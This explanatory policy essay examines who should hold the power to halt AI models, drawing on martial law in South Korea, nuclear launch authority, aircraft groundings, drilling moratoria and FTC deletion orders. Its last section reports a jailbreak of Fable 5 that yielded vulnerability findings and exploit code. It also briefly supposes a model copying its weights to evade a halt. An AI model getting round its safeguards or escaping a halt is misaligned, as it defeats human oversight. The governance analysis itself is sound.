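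Police were already closing the gates to the Assembly grounds. They let members through for about half an hour, then sealed the gates at about 11:37 p.m. Members who arrived late climbed the fence. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had also climbed in, and Lee livestreamed his climb. Special forces began landing by helicopter at about 11:48. Around 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows to get into the main building. Parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors and fought the soldiers off with fire extinguishers.

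Woo opened the session at about 12:48 a.m. Members shouted at him to hold the vote immediately, but he insisted on completing the formal steps so that nobody could dispute the result. Just after 1 a.m., all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to withdraw. Yoon waited more than three hours before announcing that he would lift martial law, at about 4:27 a.m. His cabinet approved the decision minutes later.

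The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7, when most of his party walked out. The second succeeded on December 14 by 204 votes to 85, which suspended him from office. On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court's eight sitting judges voted unanimously to remove him. They found that a political deadlock was not the kind of national emergency the constitution requires for martial law, that Yoon had not properly consulted his cabinet and that he had illegally sent troops to obstruct the Assembly. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. He appealed.

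### Why the vote worked

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution states that when a majority of all Assembly members asks for martial law to end, the president "shall comply". He has no veto and, unlike Hindenburg, he cannot dissolve the Assembly. The wording was clear enough that soldiers, officials and television viewers knew at 1 a.m. what the vote meant, although the article sets no deadline for complying.

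The voting threshold mattered too. The members needed 151 votes to lift martial law and had 190. If the constitution had required two-thirds of all members, they would have needed 200 and martial law would have continued. The first impeachment vote, which did require 200, failed four days later because only 195 members took part.

South Korea had a similar rule in May 1980, but soldiers under General Chun Doo-hwan closed the Assembly before a session at which members planned to consider lifting martial law. Martial law lasted until January 1981. In 2024, 190 members got inside to use the rule, only 39 more than the 151 needed.

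Some soldiers' reluctance to act gave legislators more time. Officers controlling the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. He did not carry out the order. A colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he told reinforcements to stop before crossing the river to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court credited both the soldiers' passivity and the citizens who blocked their way. In July 2025 legislators barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's permission, which made members' access less dependent on the goodwill of those forces.

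### Who has to act

In South Korea, as in the United States, emergency powers continue by default. Martial law has no time limit and lasts until legislators vote to end it. The two countries differ in how many votes that takes.

| Rule | For the power to continue | To end it against the president's wishes | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | The president publishes a yearly notice | A majority in both chambers | It continues |
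| The same Act since 1985 | The president publishes a yearly notice | Two-thirds of both chambers | It continues |
| Brennan Center's proposal | Congress approves it within 30 days | Either chamber withholds approval | It ends after 30 days |
| Braver and Somin's proposal | Congress passes a new law within 10 to 14 days | Either chamber withholds approval | It ends after 10 to 14 days |
| South Korea's Article 77 | Nobody has to act | A majority of all members | It continues |

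If martial law had needed the Assembly's approval to continue, Yoon would have gained nothing by keeping members out, because they could not have met to extend it. But an expiry date alone would not have protected the Assembly that night. Security officials had a list of politicians to locate, including the Speaker and both main party leaders, and could have arrested all of them in ten days. The safest design therefore combines a short expiry with a majority vote that can end the power sooner.

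Congress cannot write that combination into an ordinary statute, because *Chadha* forbids a binding vote that bypasses the president. It can set an expiry date, because the law itself ends the power and any extension requires new legislation. An AI law that let Congress end a halt order by joint resolution would add almost nothing to the powers Congress already has. An expiry date would constrain the president, but a suspect model could then return to service by default.

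Even under a good voting rule, a legislature would have less time to stop an AI halt than South Korea's National Assembly had to stop martial law. Yoon needed hundreds of soldiers to carry out his order, and their hesitation gave the Assembly time to meet. A few engineers can take a model offline before legislators hear of the order, so a vote can limit how long the halt lasts but is unlikely to prevent it.

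## Nuclear weapons: one person decides, several must carry it out

Soldiers' hesitation helped defeat Yoon's order. A US president's order to launch nuclear weapons also goes through many people, but the military has designed the system so that a few hesitant officers cannot block it. The president alone decides whether to launch. Officers then check that the order is genuine, and several of them must act together to carry it out.

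### Sole authority

The president can order a nuclear strike at any time, even if every adviser in the room objects. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to the end of the Second World War. General Leslie Groves drafted the order for the atomic bombing of Japan, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. President Harry Truman had little part in it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he forbade further atomic attacks without his express permission. Presidential control thus began as a check on the military and became formal policy in 1948.

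President Dwight Eisenhower loosened that control in the 1950s, when warning systems were poor and orders traveled slowly. He authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the orders in 1968, and later presidents withdrew the remaining advance permissions as communications improved.

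### How an order becomes a launch

The system was built to respond to a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of enemy missiles almost as soon as they take off. Officers assess the warning and bring the president into an emergency conference with advisers. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", containing communications equipment and a list of prepared strike options.

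To give the order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit" to a command center, usually the one in the Pentagon. The code identifies the president but does not unlock any weapon. The command center then takes about a minute to send the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Each crew opens a safe and compares the message with a sealed card to confirm it is authentic.

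Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys at the same time, that counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. The launch would go ahead even if the other three crews, six of the ten officers, refused. Land-based missiles can take off within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

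A two-person rule also applies long before any launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes it as the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must have passed screening and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Many weapons also have locks called permissive action links. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, they prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorized code. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* traces the locks to concerns about nuclear weapons that Eisenhower's administration had shared with NATO allies. Kennedy's administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent.

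### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, writes that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Every additional lock or key makes an unauthorized detonation less likely, but it can also fail when the president gives a genuine order.

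Engineers have reduced the conflict by designing warheads to fail safely. A barrier shields the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity, and a switch called a stronglink lets power through only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses. A person has to enter one of these patterns, because the weapon does not store it. The weapon also cannot detonate without a part called the weaklink, which breaks in a fire or crash before the stronglink can fail, so a badly damaged weapon becomes a dud. The chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

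The crews' voting system meets both halves of the requirement. A launch needs votes from two of the five crews, so one rogue crew cannot launch alone, but the order can still be carried out if the other three are dead or unwilling.

None of this protects against a genuine order that is a terrible mistake. Missile crews can confirm that an order came from the president, but they know almost nothing about the reasons for it. General Robert Kehler, who once led the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that senior officers would question an order that came without any crisis and would have to refuse an illegal one. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

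Officials have occasionally improvised a second check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the president's chief military adviser, told officers to call him if President Donald Trump ordered a launch. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block an order, and an officer who obeyed them instead of the president might have been breaking the law.

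### Proposals for a second consent

A poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation found that 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Most proposals to limit it concern a first strike, in which the United States uses nuclear weapons before an enemy does. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike, because they regard it as an act of war. Representative Scott Peters would have the secretary of defense certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defense certify that the order was valid and the attorney general certify that it was legal, unless the United States was under enemy attack.

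Opponents reply that there may be no time to get a second official's consent. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that detecting the attack and transmitting an order would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. The second official might also be dead, out of reach or opposed. If an enemy thought this could prevent retaliation, it would have less reason to fear attacking.

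That reply is strong for retaliation but weak for a first strike. The Congressional Research Service reports that people on both sides accept that a president could not consult Congress during a nuclear attack. A president who proposes a strike when no attack is under way faces no such deadline, and Kehler expects officers would use the time to ask questions.

Other objections are harder to answer. If an attack seemed imminent, officials might have to decide during the crisis whether a strike would count as the first. The president appoints the secretary of defense, so the check might be weak. A secretary who did refuse would be an unelected official overruling an elected one. Dumbacher adds in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them.

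Speed has dangers too. In 2018 a Hawaii emergency worker accidentally sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. Dumbacher describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation but schedule it for later, leaving time to discover a mistake, but doubts that the military would adopt it.

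Knight-Boyle reviews these and other proposals and finds serious drawbacks in each, concluding that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons and that only abolishing them would remove the danger.

### The arithmetic of shared authority

The advantages of giving authority to one holder, any holder or all holders jointly can be quantified. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organization's structure combines the mistakes of its members, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one member can approve it. If the project is halting an AI model, a polyarchy follows the any-one rule, while a hierarchy follows a joint-consent rule that requires unanimity.

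Suppose *n* holders judge a model independently. Each wrongly decides to stop a safe model with probability *f* and misses a real danger with probability *m*. Under the any-one rule, a safe model keeps running only if no holder decides to stop it, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A dangerous model keeps running only if they all miss the danger, which has probability *m*ⁿ. Under unanimity, a false stop requires every holder to make that mistake, which has probability *f*ⁿ, but a single miss keeps a dangerous model running, which has probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

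Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees that can require any number of votes. The chance that a three-of-five committee wrongly stops a safe model is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four and five members make that mistake. If each member does so 2 percent of the time, the sum is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵, or about 0.008 percent. The table also assumes that each holder misses a real danger 20 percent of the time.

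| Who must agree to stop the model | Chance of stopping a safe model | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder, acting alone | 2% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| All five | Almost 0 | 67% |

Two-of-five and three-of-five voting each stop fewer safe models and leave fewer dangerous ones running than a single holder does. Requiring unanimity almost never stops a safe model, but it leaves two-thirds of dangerous ones running. Missile launches also require two of five crews to turn their keys. If each crew had an independent 20 percent chance of failing to do so, the launch would fail only 0.67 percent of the time.

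The best rule depends on what the errors cost. As before, let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm if a dangerous model runs and *C* the cost of keeping a safe one off. The expected loss from a rule is

(1 − *p*) × *C* × (chance of a false stop) + *p* × *D* × (chance of a miss).

Suppose one alarm in ten is real (*p* = 0.1). The any-one rule then beats three-of-five voting if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false stop. Unanimity beats three-of-five voting only if a false stop is about 880 times as harmful as a miss. If two-of-five voting is also available, it is the best rule when a miss does between two-thirds and 130 times as much harm as a false stop. Above 130, the any-one rule is best.

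Sah and Stiglitz prove a more general result that also applies to halts. If holders are more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, and *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, the best rule never requires more than a bare majority of an odd-numbered committee.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently. If all five follow the same test report, they act as one holder, and every rule gives 2 percent false stops and 20 percent misses. If their mistakes are independent except that their shared test cannot detect one danger in ten, and each holder still misses 20 percent overall, the any-one rule misses about 10 percent of dangers, some 300 times as many as the table shows. Five agencies that all depend on the developer for their evidence therefore provide much less protection than five with their own testers.

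Leveson (2019) criticizes this kind of calculation more broadly in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Engineers often estimate a system's safety by combining the failure rates of its parts, but people and software do not fail at random like worn components. A system can also fail when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software registered a normal signal from the opening landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. Similarly, a tester might mark a model "no violation found" because a test was incomplete, and five holders might each read this as clearance.

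Adding holders can also make each one less careful. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that more guards at nuclear plants might produce less security. The guards could all fail for the same reason, leave the work to one another, or take greater risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for the first two effects but not the third. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* adds other possible effects, such as guards no longer believing they are valued members of a team, and cites some evidence of these at US plants. But Bunn concludes that these arguments are reasons to plan carefully and do not show that more guards would fail to help. For AI, a partial remedy is to make each holder record its decision before seeing the others'.

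Pressure may change all five holders' votes together if one president can dismiss them all or one company funds all their laboratories. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving institutions a legal veto over military uses of AI research, protecting those who use the veto from retaliation, and defining in advance what justifies a veto. Both safeguards would also help the holders of a power to halt AI, although the paper's evidence comes from a simple model with assumed numbers, not records of real vetoes.

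The table also leaves out delay. Suppose all five holders start at once, all would eventually vote to stop the model, and each takes two hours on average to decide, with the random variation that statisticians usually assume for waiting times. On average, the first would vote after about 24 minutes, the third after 94 minutes and the last after more than four and a half hours. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy, in which each level waits for the one below, is slower than a committee whose members work at the same time.

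Finally, the holders may not want the same thing. If one of the five is a competitor that votes to stop a safe model half the time, the chance of a false stop rises from 9.6 to 54 percent when any one holder can order a stop. The chance is 4 percent when two of the five must agree, and 0.12 percent when three must. But if all five must agree, any holder that profits from the model or is a rival state can block a stop.

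### What to make easy and what to make hard

Nuclear planners require several people to carry out a launch because nobody can undo it. Not launching usually leaves other choices. US submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president who doubts a warning can wait and still retaliate, although the consequences of waiting would be terrible if the warning were real.

Halting an AI model is easier to undo than letting it run. Engineers can switch a halted model back on, but they may not be able to retrieve one that has copied its weights to other computers. It therefore makes sense to let one or two holders stop a model and to require broader consent before it runs again. For the same reason, the case for adding a second official to a first-strike decision does not justify adding one to every AI halt.

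Suppose a restart needs four votes from the same five holders. If each wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, at least four make that mistake only 0.67 percent of the time. A safe model gets the votes it needs 99.6 percent of the time. But two hostile holders can keep a safe model off, so the developer needs a way to challenge their votes in court.

Unanimity is better suited to deleting a model. It would often block a deletion that should go ahead, but a halted model does little harm while the holders argue, provided nobody can steal it.

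Whoever carries out a halt also has to know that the order is real, or an impostor could switch off a safe model. Under the nuclear procedures, a command center can confirm the president's identity and send an order in about a minute, so similar checks need not delay an AI halt for long. Two engineers could verify the order and act together, with others on call in case one is missing or refuses.

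Making a model easy to halt becomes dangerous if it is halted too often. If a safe model sets off 50 alarms a year, the any-one rule produces about five false halts a year, while two-of-five voting produces about one every five years. A hospital that depended on the model might lose patients during each halt. If the model was helping to defend a computer network, an attacker might also try to trigger a halt. In such cases *C* is much larger, and requiring a second vote before the halt could prevent more deaths than it causes.

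If a short interruption is tolerable, the second vote can come after the model is stopped. Any one of the five holders could stop it for two days, and the halt would continue only if another agreed. At the table's error rates, 9.6 percent of alarms about a safe model would cause a brief halt, but only 0.38 percent would lead to a longer one. If two days is too long for the people who depend on the model, the first holder could stop only the dangerous capability, or only the accounts under suspicion, until a second holder reviews the evidence.

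## Regulators' stop orders: grounded aircraft, drilling and deleted models

Safety regulators often have to stop something before they know what is wrong with it. Usually one agency decides alone, though the courts and the legal conditions for restarting limit its power. The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was unusual because dozens of regulators each had to decide whether to ground the aircraft.

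### Three days in March 2019

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157. Investigators eventually linked both crashes to MCAS, a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

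After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis from that period, which a congressional committee later released, estimated that without a fix, as many as 15 more planes could crash over the fleet's lifetime.

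China's regulator was the first to act after the second crash. On March 11 it ordered its airlines to stop flying nearly 100 of the jets, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). It had little evidence beyond the fact that both planes were newly delivered and had crashed during takeoff. The FAA continued to support the plane that day. More regulators and airlines abandoned it on March 12, according to Park and Whitley's *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore* (2019).

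The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended flights that evening. It issued its order to foreign airlines, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), under a power to correct urgent safety problems. EASA reasoned that it could not rule out that the two crashes had similar causes. It skipped full consultation and described the suspension as interim.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called this a retreat, since dozens of countries had already acted. President Donald Trump announced the decision, but the legal power belonged to the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell. US law lets the administrator issue immediate orders in an air safety emergency without court approval.

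Elwell could issue the order without establishing why the planes had crashed. The order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking, which raised the "possibility of a shared cause". Planes in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, except with special permits for purposes such as storage or testing. The order had no end date. Airlines had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but a petition alone would not have lifted the grounding.

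### What the other regulators added

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later examined why the FAA had waited. FAA officials had wanted more detailed data, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The first flight data, which arrived on March 11, was too rough to compare with the Lion Air data, and other information suggested that MCAS might not be involved. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* emphasizes that some FAA engineers had noticed similarities and urged an immediate grounding. Both accounts can be true, since the officials and engineers could have disagreed about whether the same incomplete data was enough to act on.

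Nothing suggests that the other regulators had better data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 "MAX" and Boeing 737-9 "MAX" Limitation of Operations* (2019) cited outside reports of similarities. These regulators acted on weaker evidence than the FAA did, and they had less reason to defend the plane because the FAA had led its certification. Each could stop flights only within its own jurisdiction, so China's order left American planes flying, but every new grounding made the FAA's position harder to defend.

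After the first crash, regulators relied on the FAA's assessment and none of them grounded the fleet, although doing so would have prevented the second crash. As with the five holders who all read the same test report, having more regulators gave little protection against a mistake they shared.

### The conditions for flying again

Aviation regulators have the kind of restart process that Perez found missing from AI rules. The FAA had to open a proceeding on the danger immediately. It found that the crashes had a common cause, and in August 2020 it proposed fixes for public comment. It approved Boeing's redesign on November 17 and lifted the grounding the next day through *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). US airlines had to make the fixes, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the planes again. The new software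 compares readings from two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

Foreign regulators decided for themselves when the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. EASA, the European regulator, cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The FAA could keep a foreign-registered MAX out of US airspace if its home country did not require the redesign or something equally safe. In effect, one regulator could stop flights in its territory at once, but an international flight could resume only when the regulators at both ends were satisfied.

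The 20-month grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to a report carried by 2LT. A stop can be much shorter when the fault is easier to find. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA grounded 171 planes within hours. Later that month it approved an inspection procedure, and each plane could fly again once it passed. If testers find one specific way around an AI model's safeguards, the model may be able to return to service similarly quickly. A model that acts against its operator's instructions for reasons nobody understands is closer to the 2019 case.

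### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The US government had more trouble defending a stop order that covered a whole industry. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left a BP well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits for drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, but let existing wells keep producing oil. Salazar relied on rules that allow suspensions when offshore work threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm.

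Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to the drilling companies, sued with other firms. On June 22, 2010, Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. He held that the companies would probably prove it arbitrary, because the government had not explained how one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. The government's safety report discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet but never explained the moratorium's 500-foot limit. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. The report implied that outside engineers had endorsed the blanket ban, but most of them had not.

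"Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. Nine years later, regulators decided that all 737 MAXs might be dangerous because they shared a design. The Gulf rigs, by contrast, had different operators, crews and equipment. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than planes of the same design, so a fault in one is good evidence that the others have it too. Feldman's objection would apply much more strongly to an order that halted every company's models because one company's had failed.

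A blanket order can still be reasonable if the companies share a weakness. In one test, the blades meant to cut through a pipe and seal a well failed on three of six rigs. The spill was also using all the available cleanup and containment equipment, so none was left for a second blowout. The government made these arguments more fully when it tried again to halt drilling.

### What the court did and did not restrain

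Feldman's injunction barred officials from enforcing the May 28 order and the notice that carried it out, but not from issuing another order. On July 8 an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, and four days later Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second with 22 pages of reasons. The new order defined the wells by their equipment instead of their depth, but in September, in his second *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* ruling (2010), Feldman found that it covered exactly the same rigs. It also had the same expiry date, November 30, although Salazar could lift it earlier if drilling safety, well containment and spill response improved enough.

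The companies gained little from their court victory. Six days after the injunction, an Interior official told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming. One executive understood this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, but operators still needed permits under stricter rules, and until February 2011 the government approved no new deepwater wells of the kind it had banned.

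Feldman later held the government in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. A divided appeals court reversed that decision in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013). Southwick wrote that the injunction was based on the government's failure to explain the moratorium and did not prohibit a new one, even if it was identical. He said the case would have been "very different" if Feldman had found that the law did not allow a blanket ban, but Feldman had not decided that question.

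An AI developer could likewise win in court, only for officials to issue a new halt order before it could relaunch its model. A judge could guard against this by requiring the government to ask permission before issuing a new order on the same evidence. The government would still need the power to act at once on new evidence.

The moratorium did less economic damage than some people had feared. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a US government report, put the temporary loss at up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and the drop in drilling companies' spending at $1.8 billion. The Interior Department had predicted 23,000 lost jobs, but many companies kept their crews. *New Study* (Van Ryan, 2010), published by the oil industry's trade association, promoted an estimate of more than 19,500 lost jobs.

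A later analysis by Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that employment rose in Louisiana's most oil-dependent parishes. But billions of dollars in cleanup spending reached the region at the same time, so the rise does not show that the ban was harmless. BP, whose well had failed, also set up a $100 million fund with its own money, not the regulator's, for rig workers in hardship because of the moratorium, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, part of the presidential commission's account of the spill.

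### Court first or order first

Feldman reviewed the moratorium after it had begun, but some laws require a judge to agree before anything stops. Two US statutes from 1970 differ on this.

| Point | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | A federal judge, at the labor secretary's request | A federal judge, or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if a lawsuit could not protect people in time |
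| Trigger | A danger likely to cause death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" |
| Check before the stop | The judge must agree | The EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information |
| Duration | At most five days if the judge has not notified the employer, but longer orders are possible after notice | At most 60 days for an EPA order, unless the EPA sues within that time |

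A workplace inspector who finds a trench about to collapse can warn the workers and their employer, but cannot close the site. A federal mine inspector, who works under a different law, can order workers out of a mine on the spot.

Getting a court order first can be quick. During a severe smog in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971, the EPA persuaded a judge in the middle of the night to order 23 companies to cut back or shut down. But the smog had been building for days, and anyone could see it. A judge asked to halt an AI model might have an hour to assess secret test results, with only the government's experts to explain them.

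The Clean Air Act lets the EPA act within that hour, but its order lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues. If it sues in time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. In May 2021 the EPA stopped the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The government sued in July, just before the order would have lapsed. An AI law could likewise let an agency issue an emergency order but require it to go to court to extend it.

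The workplace law also lets workers in danger ask a court to compel action if the labor secretary arbitrarily refuses to seek a stop. A similar right for AI could let a hospital go to court if the regulator ignored its warning that a model was malfunctioning.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models and the data used to build them. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, used some of the photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

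The FTC investigated, drafted a complaint and negotiated a settlement, which it announced in January 2021. After a period for public comment, the commissioners made the order final in May. Everalbum then had 90 days to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photos, so the deletion probably disrupted its customers very little.

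The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and in 2023 from Ring, which had used customers' home videos to train its algorithms. Its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a case about safety, since the FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using such systems for five years, delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other firms that held them to delete them too.

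All four companies agreed to their orders, so no trial tested the FTC's evidence or settled when destroying a model is a proportionate remedy. The slow process was appropriate because deletion is irreversible. In the data cases, deletion also prevented a company from keeping a product it had built by breaking the law, which a temporary halt would not have done.

A developer's sworn statement would be weak proof that no copies of a dangerous frontier model remained, because the developer may not know about a stolen one. A regulator could keep the model offline while inspectors traced the copies, and order deletion only after the developer had a chance to contest the evidence in court.

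## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to order two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The government relied on them because it had no law for stopping AI models like those that let regulators ground aircraft and shut refineries. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time.

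### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and screened requests with classifiers. These smaller AI systems block anything resembling a cyberattack and pass the request to an older model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, for finding and fixing software flaws.

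Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. In the first call they gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic left the model running. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a license "until further notice" to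 give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but Americans could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone that night.

That Sunday, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

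Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

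### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone who learned the technique could have used abilities that Anthropic had tried to limit to selected partners.

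In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities it had seen as a result were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit.

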